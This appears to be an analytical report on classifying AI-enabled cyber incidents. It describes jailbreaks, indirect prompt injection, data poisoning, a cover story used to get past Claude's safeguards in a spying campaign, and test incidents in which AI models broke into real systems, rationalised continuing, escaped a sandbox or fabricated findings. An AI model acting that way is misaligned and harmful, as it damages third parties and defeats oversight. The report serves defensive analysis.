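The main public evidence of how criminals and governments use AI comes from AI companies' reports on the accounts they have caught. In January 2025, Google's threat intelligence team reported that government-backed groups linked to more than 20 countries had used its Gemini models for tasks such as research, translation and fixing code. It found that these groups worked faster but had not gained new kinds of attack. OpenAI similarly reported in October 2025 that the operations it had disrupted mostly added AI to existing methods.

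Other reports from 2025 suggest larger changes. In August, Anthropic described a criminal who seemed to depend on its Claude model to make ransomware for sale, which is an effect on access. In November, it reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude for most of the technical work in a spying campaign, and Google described malware that queried a language model while running. The two November cases are closer to changes in capability. These reports predate the models that AISI tested in 2026, so attackers could probably do more with the newest models than the reports describe.

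The reports can't show how common AI-enabled attacks are. Each company sees only its own users, so a criminal who uses one company's model to choose a target and another's to write the malware may look fairly harmless to both. A company may see what someone asked for without learning whether the attack worked. It also can't count the people it failed to notice, who are probably more careful than those it caught. If a company bans twice as many accounts as last year, misuse or detection may have increased.

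The reports also do not settle how much of an unskilled attacker's success is due to AI. Criminals could already rent ransomware and other tools from specialists. *Securing Cyberspace for Peace* (Mraz, 2026) describes how this market gives unskilled people advanced capabilities and makes attacks more frequent and more severe. The right comparison for a beginner with a chatbot is therefore often a beginner with a rented ransomware kit. AI might add little for someone who can afford the kit, but much more for someone who wants an attack that nobody sells.

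### Limiting means

The simplest restriction is for a model to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI tested its models with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards, and found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, eight attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success:

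1 − 0.915^8 ≈ 0.51

Real attempts aren't independent, and one answer is rarely enough for a whole attack, but the calculation shows why companies also monitor for repeated attempts. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky and looks for misuse across several conversations. Anthropic's Fable has a two-stage check, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. The first stage looks for signs of misuse in the model's internal activity, and then a separate classifier checks again. At the time of Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a weaker model answered the queries that the system caught, which happened in under 5% of sessions on average.

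These checks also block some legitimate security work. Anthropic accepted this with Fable 5.1, which let everyone look for flaws in source code but whose classifiers still blocked some harmless requests. Allowing people to find flaws while restricting help with exploiting them is a sensible compromise, but attackers can also use flaws found in another company's code.

Bans remove people whom a company has already identified. They can interrupt an operation and delay an attacker, but someone with a stolen identity can open another account or switch to another company. Bans are probably most useful against attackers who need long, uninterrupted access to a particular model.

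Verified access is meant to help defenders without helping everyone else. About 200 organisations had access to Mythos before Anthropic released Fable, and OpenAI offers its most advanced cyber capabilities to vetted users through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Restricting access in this way directly limits the number of armed users, in Coupland's sense. But a large bank can prove its identity more easily than a volunteer who maintains a small but important piece of software. Each new member also adds an account that someone could steal or misuse, so it will be harder to keep attackers out of a programme as it grows to include most defenders.

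All of these measures depend on the company controlling the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the company's monitoring. The RAND report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a developer and defines five levels of security against them, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a co-author's company. Keeping weights in a few secure places helps, but the knowledge of how to train a model is harder to protect. A later RAND report points out that it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

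### What downloadable weights change

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to use. This lets people adapt the models, keep their data private and do some kinds of safety research. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that publishing weights also weakens or removes each of the restrictions.

| Measure | When the developer hosts the model | When anyone can download it |
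|---|---|---|
| Refusals | The model declines many harmful requests | Users can often train the refusals away |
| Monitoring | The developer can detect and stop misuse | Users can run the model where nobody is watching |
| Account bans | The developer can cut off a known attacker | There is no account to close |
| Verified access | Only vetted users get the riskiest capabilities | Everyone gets the same capabilities |
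| Protection of weights | Secrecy keeps copies away from thieves | There is nothing left to steal |

A developer can also withdraw a hosted model that turns out to be more dangerous than expected, but can't recall copies that people have downloaded. When a downloadable model does refuse a request, the refusal may be easy to get past. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

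How much this matters depends on how far such models lag behind the best ones. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as good at short cyber tasks as the best models from February 2026. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a leading model from November 2025. The gap was therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of these models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

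Downloadable models can also be cheap to run. A long run on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so $1,000 would buy 11 runs with Opus or 840 with DeepSeek. But DeepSeek V4-Pro made less progress on "The Last Ones" than a model that was not among the best of 2025, and hundreds of attempts are of little use if they all get stuck at the same point.

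OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. If downloadable models stay four to seven months behind, one with similar cyber capabilities would appear between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether downloadable models will match the most recent jumps in capability, so the wait could be longer. If the estimate is roughly right, restrictions on Astra give defenders a few months to prepare before attackers can get similar capabilities without those restrictions.

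## What makes a target vulnerable, and what if the target is an AI system?

A few months' warning only helps defenders who can use the time to become harder to harm. In the model, that means reducing vulnerability, which *Cyber-sensorium* places in "the systems or people potentially impacted". Systems and people are vulnerable in different ways, and there is usually an organisation between them, so it helps to divide vulnerability into three layers:

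- a flaw in a system, such as a defect that lets an outsider run commands on it;
- the organisation's ability to prevent an attack and to recover from one;
- people's dependence on the service that the organisation provides.

The CyberPeace Institute mentions all three without separating them. Its report refers to weaknesses in individual computers, the length of the downtime, and how critical the service is to the population.

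### Two hospitals with the same flaw

Suppose two hospitals let staff connect from home through the same type of network gateway, which has a flaw. Attackers like such devices because they typically lack the monitoring software that organisations put on ordinary computers, according to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026*. A gang gets into both hospitals' networks and encrypts their files.

Hospital A has offline backups and has practised working on paper, so its systems are back in 2 days. Hospital B kept its backups on the same network, and the gang encrypted those too. Hospital B must then choose to "pay or rebuild", as Google Cloud puts it. It rebuilds, which takes 20 days. Hospital A is also in a city, where most emergency patients can quickly reach another hospital, while most of Hospital B's can't.

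| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the gateway | Same | Same |
| Emergency patients per day | 40 | 40 |
| Days without computer systems | 2 | 20 |
| Patients with no other hospital nearby | 25% | 75% |
| Patients whose care is seriously delayed | 40 × 2 × 0.25 = 20 | 40 × 20 × 0.75 = 600 |

The same flaw delays care for 30 times as many patients at Hospital B. Slower recovery accounts for a factor of 10 and greater dependence for a factor of 3. Hospital B would have had 60 delayed patients with A's backups, or 200 with A's neighbours. These numbers are invented, and a delay is not itself an injury, but the example shows how the effects of the layers can multiply. Security teams often rank flaws by a severity score from 0 to 10, and its basic version would be the same for both hospitals.

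The layers also differ in who can act on them. The manufacturer can repair the gateway and the hospital can pay for backups, but probably only a government can do much about how far patients live from the nearest other hospital.

Attackers can also make a target more vulnerable. A gang that destroys a hospital's backups before locking its files resembles the attackers in Taback and Coupland's study who tied up a journalist first. As in that study, it would be hard to tell how much of the extra harm came from the vulnerability and how much from the gang's determination to do harm.

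### AI helps both to repair flaws and to exploit them

AI has probably changed the first layer most. When defenders use AI to find a flaw in software, the supplier can write a patch that makes everyone who installs it safer. But attackers may use AI to find the flaw first. Once a patch is published, they can also use AI to compare the old and new versions of the program more quickly, learn what was wrong, and attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch.

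Suppose AI lets a supplier repair a flaw 50 days sooner, but also lets attackers work out how to exploit the flaw from the published patch in 1 day instead of 14. An organisation that installs patches after 3 days is now exposed to these attackers for 2 days instead of none, but it is probably better off because it also spends 50 fewer days with an unrepaired flaw. An organisation that takes 43 days is exposed to them for 42 days instead of 29. It also gets the patch sooner, so whether it is better off depends on how likely attackers were to find the flaw without the patch.

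Defenders have strong tools, such as the Mythos models that Anthropic provides through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing critical software. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2, the generally available version of the newer model, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, although Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as before. If so, defenders without special access should face fewer needless refusals.

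Finding more flaws doesn't help much if nobody has time to fix them. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* argues that reports of flaws exceed the capacity to deal with them. It cites two flaw-reporting programmes that shut down because of the backlog, one belonging to cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool, and the other run by the company HackerOne.

### How quickly attackers and defenders act

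Google's threat analysts measure the average time between the release of a patch and the first exploitation of the flaw. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, the average was 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative number means exploitation began before a patch was available.

The trend is alarming, but it doesn't follow that most exploited flaws have no patch when attacks begin. If attackers exploit three flaws 5 days after the patch and a fourth 43 days before it, the mean is −7 days:

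(5 + 5 + 5 − 43) / 4 = −7

In that example, fast patching would still protect against three of the four. The average also covers only flaws that somebody exploited, and attackers never use most flaws. But the number of exploited flaws is growing. Rapid7, a security company, counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 in 2024.

Defenders have been taking longer to fix security flaws. The 2026 edition of the annual data breach study by Verizon, a telecommunications company, covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that exploited flaws overtook stolen passwords and other credentials as the most common way in for the first time in the study's 19 years. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* puts exploited flaws at 31% of breaches. The typical time to resolve a flaw fully rose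 from 32 days to 43, and the median organisation faced about 50% more critical flaws than the year before.

These two changes make each other worse. In a steady state, the number of unresolved flaws is the rate at which they arrive multiplied by how long each stays open:

1.5 × (43 / 32) ≈ 2.0

An organisation that had both changes would have about twice as many critical flaws open at any one time. This estimate is rough because the formula needs a mean. The Center for Internet Security describes the 43 days as a mean, but Tenable describes the 11-day increase as a change in the median.

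The 43-day figure covers the flaws that organisations had to fix, while Google's −7 covers only those that attackers used, so the two can't be combined to conclude that organisations are exposed for 50 days. Organisations may also fix the most dangerous flaws first.

The average also doesn't show which organisations patch late. If one organisation takes 3 days and another takes 83, the average is 43 days, but the second is a much easier target. Hospitals may often be slow to patch because they can't always switch off a scanner or a ward's computers to install an update, and small organisations may have nobody responsible for updates. A study that linked patching times to the size and type of organisation would be more useful for finding vulnerable people than a single average.

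It is unclear how much of this is due to AI. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, Verizon's researchers blame organisations' growing inability to keep up with patching more than AI-assisted exploitation, though they expect new models to make things worse. Their data end in October 2025, before the release of the models that completed AISI's hardest tests, so the figures for 2026 could look quite different.

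### Three ways to attack an AI system

An AI system can also be the target. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the system will read. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden text telling an agent to forward the last month of internal messages to the attacker. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text and may follow it. In direct prompt injection, someone types the instructions into the chat.

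This kind of flaw is harder to repair than an ordinary software defect because no single faulty line of code causes it. A language model receives its user's instructions and the contents of the email as one stream of text, and it has to work out which parts to obey. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

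In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in the data that a developer will use for training, so that the finished model misbehaves in a way the attacker has chosen. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a language model produce gibberish whenever its prompt contained a certain phrase. The number needed hardly changed with model size, although the largest model they tested was much smaller than a frontier system. A company that uses a poisoned model may be vulnerable even if its own systems have no flaw.

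The third kind of attack is theft of the model's weights. It may do no immediate harm to anyone except the developer, whose service can carry on as usual. The main danger comes later, because the thief can use a private copy without the developer monitoring it, practise prompt injections on it as often as they like, and then use the best ones on the developer's customers.

### How often prompt injection works

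*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public contest run by Gray Swan, a security company, with AISI and several AI developers. In the contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and give the user no sign of it in its final reply. In one scenario, a fake marketing email contained instructions for an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

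All 13 models were vulnerable, and about 3.2% of attempts (8,648) succeeded. The contestants had some advantages over real attackers, who would rarely see the conversation so far or know exactly which action to trigger. But they had only a single turn, so they could not adjust the attack in response to what the agent did. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

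That contest took place in late 2025, and the models have improved since. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists further rounds up to August 2026. Gray Swan also reuses successful attacks from the contests as a benchmark for newer models. The results below come from several tests:

| Model | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 13 models from late 2025 | Public contest, per attempt | 0.5% to 8.5% |
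| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests of indirect attacks, average | 3.77% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser | Adaptive attacker, per attempt, no safeguards | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser | The same, with safeguards | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 in a browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |

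Rows from different tests aren't comparable, because the attackers, tasks and number of attempts differ. The OpenAI figure comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), which also reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded. An agent may be nearly impossible to hijack through its chat window but still fairly vulnerable through its email.

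Even within the Gray Swan benchmark, the comparison between companies is imperfect. Anthropic, which published the results, says that between 24% and 53% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts against most models from other developers. Its own models ran without defences specific to prompt injection, but with filters that passed 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model. Anthropic doesn't know whether the other companies' models had extra safeguards. The attack success rate for Fable 5.1 also varied by setting, from 4.1% when it controlled a computer through the screen to 0.3% when it was programming and zero when it used other tools.

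A fixed set of attacks also goes out of date. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 within 15 attempts, but after Gray Swan added new attacks and scenarios, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model. The zero for Opus 5 in a browser is impressive but may have the same weakness. In November 2026, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reported successful attacks on frontier models from every provider it tested, including Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so independent tests would be useful, though a working attack is easy to demonstrate.

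Attackers are more likely to succeed if they keep trying. An attack on a computer-controlling agent running Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, worked 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. VentureBeat reports that by the 200th attempt, the chance of at least one success was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

The success rate per attempt mostly measures how hard it is to find an attack that works, so many users can be at risk even when the rate is low. An attacker can try thousands of messages on their own account and send only the best one. Because many people's agents run on the same model, a message that works on one may work on a large share of them.

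Anthropic's products use one system to inspect incoming material for hidden instructions before the model acts on it. In Claude Code, its programming tool, a second system blocks dangerous actions the model tries to take, so an attack has to get past both. According to VentureBeat, such safeguards account for the fall from 31.5% to 0.5% for Opus 4.8.

An organisation can also limit what the agent can do. An agent with no way to send messages can't forward an inbox, even if someone has hijacked it. The agent's abilities are part of the second layer of vulnerability, and limiting them helps whether or not the model detects an attack. But it also makes the agent less useful, so many companies will be reluctant to do it. Asking the user to check is less reliable, because the attacker can make the agent's reply look normal.

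### Is a hijacked agent a vulnerability or a means?

A hijacked AI agent is hard to classify in the intent, means and vulnerability model because it is both a vulnerability for its owner and a means for the attacker. It let the attacker in, and it is often a better tool than the attacker could buy because it already has the owner's passwords and permissions. The thieves who robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, for example, hijacked one of its AI tools.

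Both labels are correct, but applying both to the whole incident would count the agent twice. Applying only one would hide either how the attacker got in or how they did the damage.

It seems better to divide the attack into steps and give the agent one code in each. The agent is a vulnerability in the step where the attacker takes it over, and a means in any later step where it does the attacker's work. A new step begins whenever control passes to someone or something else, or the attack moves to a new target. The analyst records harm in the step where it occurs but counts the whole attack as one incident.

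A hypothetical clinic uses an AI agent to read email and manage appointments. An attacker sends a message with hidden instructions, the agent sends back 2,000 patient records, and the attacker blackmails the patients.

| Step | Intent | Means | Vulnerability | Code for the clinic's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The attacker's email takes over the agent | To control the agent | An email and the skill to write it | The agent obeys text in emails | Vulnerability |
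| 2. The agent sends out the records | To steal the records | The agent and its permissions | The clinic set no limit on exports | Means |
| 3. The attacker blackmails the patients | To get money | The records and a chatbot | The patients fear exposure | None |

The rule works fairly well here. It separates the clinic's agent from the attacker's chatbot, which would otherwise both appear as "AI". It also shows that the clinic could have stopped the theft at step 2 even after failing at step 1. The incident is both an attack on an AI system and an AI-enabled attack, and the table shows which steps justify each description.

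The case is harder if nobody finds the email. Investigators would see an agent that sent out records without being asked, and might conclude that it acted on its own. They should record step 1 as "unknown" instead of leaving it out, because a good prompt injection is hard to detect. If the attacker had poisoned the agent's training data, step 1 would have happened months earlier at another company and would be even harder to discover.

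Coders could still disagree about where one step ends. If the agent reads the email and sends the records within a single response, a coder might reasonably treat that as one event. Before using the rule on real incidents, researchers would need to have two people code the same cases separately and check how often they agree.

### Does this blame the victim?

Some may object that listing the victim's vulnerability as a cause of the harm shifts blame away from the attacker. If a database records that a hospital had no backups, a minister may find it easier to criticise the hospital than to pursue a gang abroad. Victims who expect criticism may also be less willing to report attacks, which would make the data less complete.

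Coupland and Taback reply in *Cyber-sensorium* that an analyst can use the approach without deciding whether an attack was wrong or illegal. The reply is incomplete but correct, because something can contribute to harm without being anyone's fault. A patient who lives far from the next hospital, for example, is more vulnerable to a ransomware attack, and nobody would blame them for that.

But the same paper recommends that researchers analyse the resulting database "to indicate accountability", so people would use the facts to make judgements. The choice of which facts to record affects who gets blamed. A form with a box for missing backups but none for the hospital's budget makes the hospital look careless, even if every entry is true.

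The three layers help because they separate the organisation from the people who depend on it. After the attack on Vastaamo, the authorities fined the company for breaking data-protection rules, according to the CyberPeace Institute. The fine doesn't imply any fault by its patients, who had no control over the company's security and had good reason to tell a therapist the truth.

Analysts should also record whether the victim could have addressed the weakness. If exploitation often begins before a patch is available, many organisations with an unrepaired flaw had no way to repair it. A database that listed them as "unpatched" would be accurate but would make them look as negligent as an organisation that had ignored a patch for months.

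## How does the model classify actual incidents?

Whether a victim could have fixed a weakness is only one of the things an analyst has to record before comparing real incidents. A simple form for doing this has five entries:

- harm: who was worse off and in what way, with "unknown" kept apart from "none";
- intent: recorded separately for the people, organisations and AI agents involved;
- means: the tools, skill, money and labour behind the attack;
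- vulnerability: weaknesses in the system, the organisation and the position of the people who depend on it;
- role of AI: which steps an AI system carried out, and whose system it was.

Each entry also gets a confidence rating. Confidence is high if independent sources agree or anyone can check the evidence, medium if the entry depends on one well-placed source, and low if it is mostly inference.

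The four cases below, from 2025 and 2026, are a demanding test of the form because AI played a different part in each. They are not a representative sample.

### A spying campaign that used Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign by people using Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes roughly 30 targets in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. It spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying some of the organisations affected.

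The operators chose the targets and built a system that divided each attack into small technical tasks for several copies of Claude. Each task looked harmless by itself. The operators also told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Claude searched for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to the spies. The operators stepped in mainly to approve the move from looking for weaknesses to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials, and the final choice of data to take.

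Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, but this share of the labour depends on what is counted. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the human for five to twenty minutes. At the midpoints of these ranges, the human's share of the time was about 4–5%. But humans picked every target and could stop the attack at each approval point, so their share of the control was much larger than their share of the labour by either measure.

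The intent entry is therefore fairly easy to fill in. The operators wanted intelligence, and Claude was pursuing the tasks they gave it under a false description of their purpose. The operators' identity is less certain. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence", as SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) notes, but medium confidence seems right. Anthropic's report does not include the technical traces that outsiders would need to check the attribution, and it is a little puzzling that a state-backed group would run a secret operation on a foreign company's model, where the company could watch and ban it.

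For means, the form shows that AI mostly replaced labour. The group relied on freely available security tools and put its effort into connecting them to Claude. It was well resourced and professionally organised, so the case is evidence that AI makes a strong attacker more productive. Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out attacks like this, which may be true, but this case doesn't show that a beginner could have done it. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting credentials that did not work. The operators had to check its results, which took back some of the time they had saved.

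The harm and vulnerability entries are nearly empty. Claude extracted credentials and sensitive operational data from some targets, but Anthropic did not name the victims, describe their defences in any detail or say how many people the stolen data concerned. Such gaps are probably typical of spying, where the victim often has reasons to keep quiet and the harm may come years later or never.

The trick that the operators played on Claude seems to belong under means, since they could be seen as ordinary account holders who used a cover story to get past a safeguard. Another careful coder might call it an attack on an AI system and list Claude's susceptibility to the story as a vulnerability. But the 30 targets had no control over Claude and could not have fixed that weakness, so coding it as a vulnerability would make them look easier to harm than they were.

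The model has no category for Anthropic's role. Anthropic was neither perpetrator nor victim, but it noticed the attacks and helped end the campaign by cutting off the accounts. It could also see the attempts that failed, whereas the University of Maryland's database, which requires a discernible effect on an identifiable victim, would include at most the handful that succeeded.

### Tests in which Claude entered real systems

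Nobody wanted a real attack in the incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four occasions on which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which built the tests, had left the connection open. The models ran without the cyber misuse safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public products, because the purpose was to measure what they could do.

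| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence to the contrary |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
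| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Decided that the internet was a replica, then stopped when it realised otherwise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after being unable to abort its task | Anthropic had made only a preliminary assessment |

The Opus 4.7 incident consisted of four runs against the same company, so there were seven runs in all. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

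Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), gives more detail about the harm. Opus 4.7 got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data, which Anthropic considered the most serious impact. Mythos 5's package stayed online for about an hour, and the security company's malware scanner installed it automatically, although the model had not been targeting that company. But Mythos 5's behaviour worried Anthropic most. The most harmful incident was therefore not the one with the most worrying behaviour, which is a good reason to keep harm and intent in separate entries.

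It also helps here to consider each party's intent separately. Anthropic's staff wanted to measure the models' skill, and each model was trying to get the hidden information. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the connection was open. The people who instructed the models did in a sense intend an attack, because they told the models to attack something, but they meant a fictional target.

The models' behavior is harder to classify, and Anthropic changed its own assessment within about six weeks. In July it thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models had arguably reasonable grounds for thinking that everything was simulated. By September it had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. It now faulted the models for biased reasoning, because they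 interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and for recklessness, because they kept trying to finish the task even when this could do harm.

The best evidence for the new answer comes from experiments in which Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 at various points in the incident and edited what it saw. When the edits made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed the same outputs to separate copies of the model without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to take the outputs as signs of a real system.

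The same method makes the research model look worse. It stopped by itself in the actual incident, but kept attacking in most runs when Anthropic restarted it. A coder who had only the original transcript would probably judge it too favourably. Opus 4.7 looks somewhat better, because it went ahead with the attack much less often once Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

The entry for what Mythos 5 was pursuing is disputed. One coder might write "to complete an exercise it mistakenly believed was harmless" and another "to complete the task whether or not it was harmless". The experiments support the second description, but Anthropic was studying its own product and called its evidence about the model's internal state weak. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, has agreed to investigate all four incidents, so the entry may change again.

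Means and vulnerability are easier to classify than intent. Anthropic reported that the models in the three incidents it disclosed in July used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and did not need complex flaws. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by then, and neither had noticed the intrusion. These targets were easy, so the incidents provide little evidence about whether the models could have broken into a well-defended company.

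The model's biggest omission in this case is the conduct of whoever ran the test. Neither company had properly checked the connection or watched the logs during the tests, and the prompts set no limits on where the AI models could look. Anthropic thinks the AI models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompts had clearly stated which systems were in scope. TechSpot quotes the company calling the incidents a "failure of operational security". A coder could file these failures under vulnerability, but a separate entry for the conduct of anyone responsible for controlling the attacker would be clearer, because the weakness was the tester's and the harm fell on third parties.

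The form also has no entry for detection, which was slow. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and found three of its own incidents the next day. The earliest dated from April. Its search missed the Opus 4.6 incident, which happened in January and was discovered only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It also tested whether its monitoring systems would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Monitors that block actions as they happen did well, but those that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning.

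### Similar incidents at other companies

Other developers have also had test incidents, which should be coded separately from Claude's. OpenAI's models got out of an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The Claude models went through a connection that was already open. A coder should therefore record OpenAI's isolation as a defence that the models overcame, whereas Anthropic's tests had no working barrier.

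AISI reported an incident of its own on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 access to the internet, where the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Because the access was intentional, the entry for the tester's conduct would concern how AISI limited and supervised the model.

Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed a similar incident involving three companies, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). In both cases the developer's model carried out the break-in, so the role of AI is clear. The model's goal, and whether it had reason to think the target was simulated, should stay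 "unknown" until someone examines the transcripts as closely as Anthropic examined Claude's.

Anthropic recreated parts of these incidents in simulations to compare models. In a recreated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The difference is encouraging, but the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was correct in this case.

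### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, a large exchange. Five days later, Binance (2026) published an initial report that traced the preparation back to June. An engineer on its wallet team had searched online for a developer tool and downloaded a tampered version. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what he did and who worked with him.

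In September the attackers approached a second engineer through a recruitment site, posing as a company that did not exist. After several interviews, including a video call with a supposed chief executive, he downloaded a coding test that contained malware. Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that on 20 October the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to send orders to the service that approves transfers.

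The first wallets lost 233 million units of the currency XRP within four minutes. Binance suspended withdrawals, but this did not stop all the transfers, because the attackers had used a feature of the Ethereum network to give their own program some control over one of Binance's wallets. The program worked independently of Binance's withdrawal system. The last unauthorised transfer went through nearly four hours after the first.

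Money makes the harm entry unusually precise. Binance and its partners froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion:

2.85 / 6.34 ≈ 45%

That leaves roughly $3.5 billion missing, although the value changes with market prices. Binance promised to cover its customers' losses, so most of the lasting loss seems to fall on Binance. IBTimes UK's *Binance Sees $4.65B Withdrawal Spike After Hack* (2026) reports that customers withdrew a net $4.72 billion afterwards. The withdrawals are an impact of the theft, but an analyst shouldn't add them to the harm, because those customers still have their money.

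The attackers' immediate aim was clearly theft, but their identity is less certain. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor within days (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). That was much faster than the attribution of the Viasat attack. North Korea denies responsibility, and the agencies presumably have evidence they haven't published, so this entry gets medium confidence.

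In the Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, security executive Ori Segal argued that the attackers needed no AI for the other steps, and that the only new element was an AI tool that belonged to the victim. This fits the published account well, because fake interviews, malware and stolen credentials are old methods that a patient group could have used ten years ago.

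*Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, told the Oxford Union how frequent such hacks had become as AI helped attackers. He and Segal could both be right, since Zhao was describing a trend and Segal a single theft. But even if the attackers in that theft didn't need AI, they may have used a chatbot to prepare the interviews or write the malware. The form should record "victim's tool, in one step" and, for the attackers' own AI, "unknown".

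Landymore (2026) offers a third explanation in the headline of *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, blaming employees for "vibe coding", or having AI write their software. That seems to put too much weight on the June download. The engineer wanted the developer tool in order to install a popular AI coding product, but the attackers could have tampered with any program that engineers often search for.

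The rule of coding a hijacked agent step by step makes Binance's tool a vulnerability where the attackers took it over and a means where it helped them reach the two developers. Coders might dispute whether anyone hijacked it. If the attackers simply opened it on the second engineer's computer and gave it instructions under his name, the tool followed instructions from someone who appeared to be an authorised user, as it was designed to do. The weakness would then lie in how much the tool let one engineer do to his colleagues' systems, and better detection of hidden instructions would not have helped. Such detection might have worked if the attackers had instead slipped instructions into something the tool read. Binance calls the tool "compromised", which doesn't settle the question.

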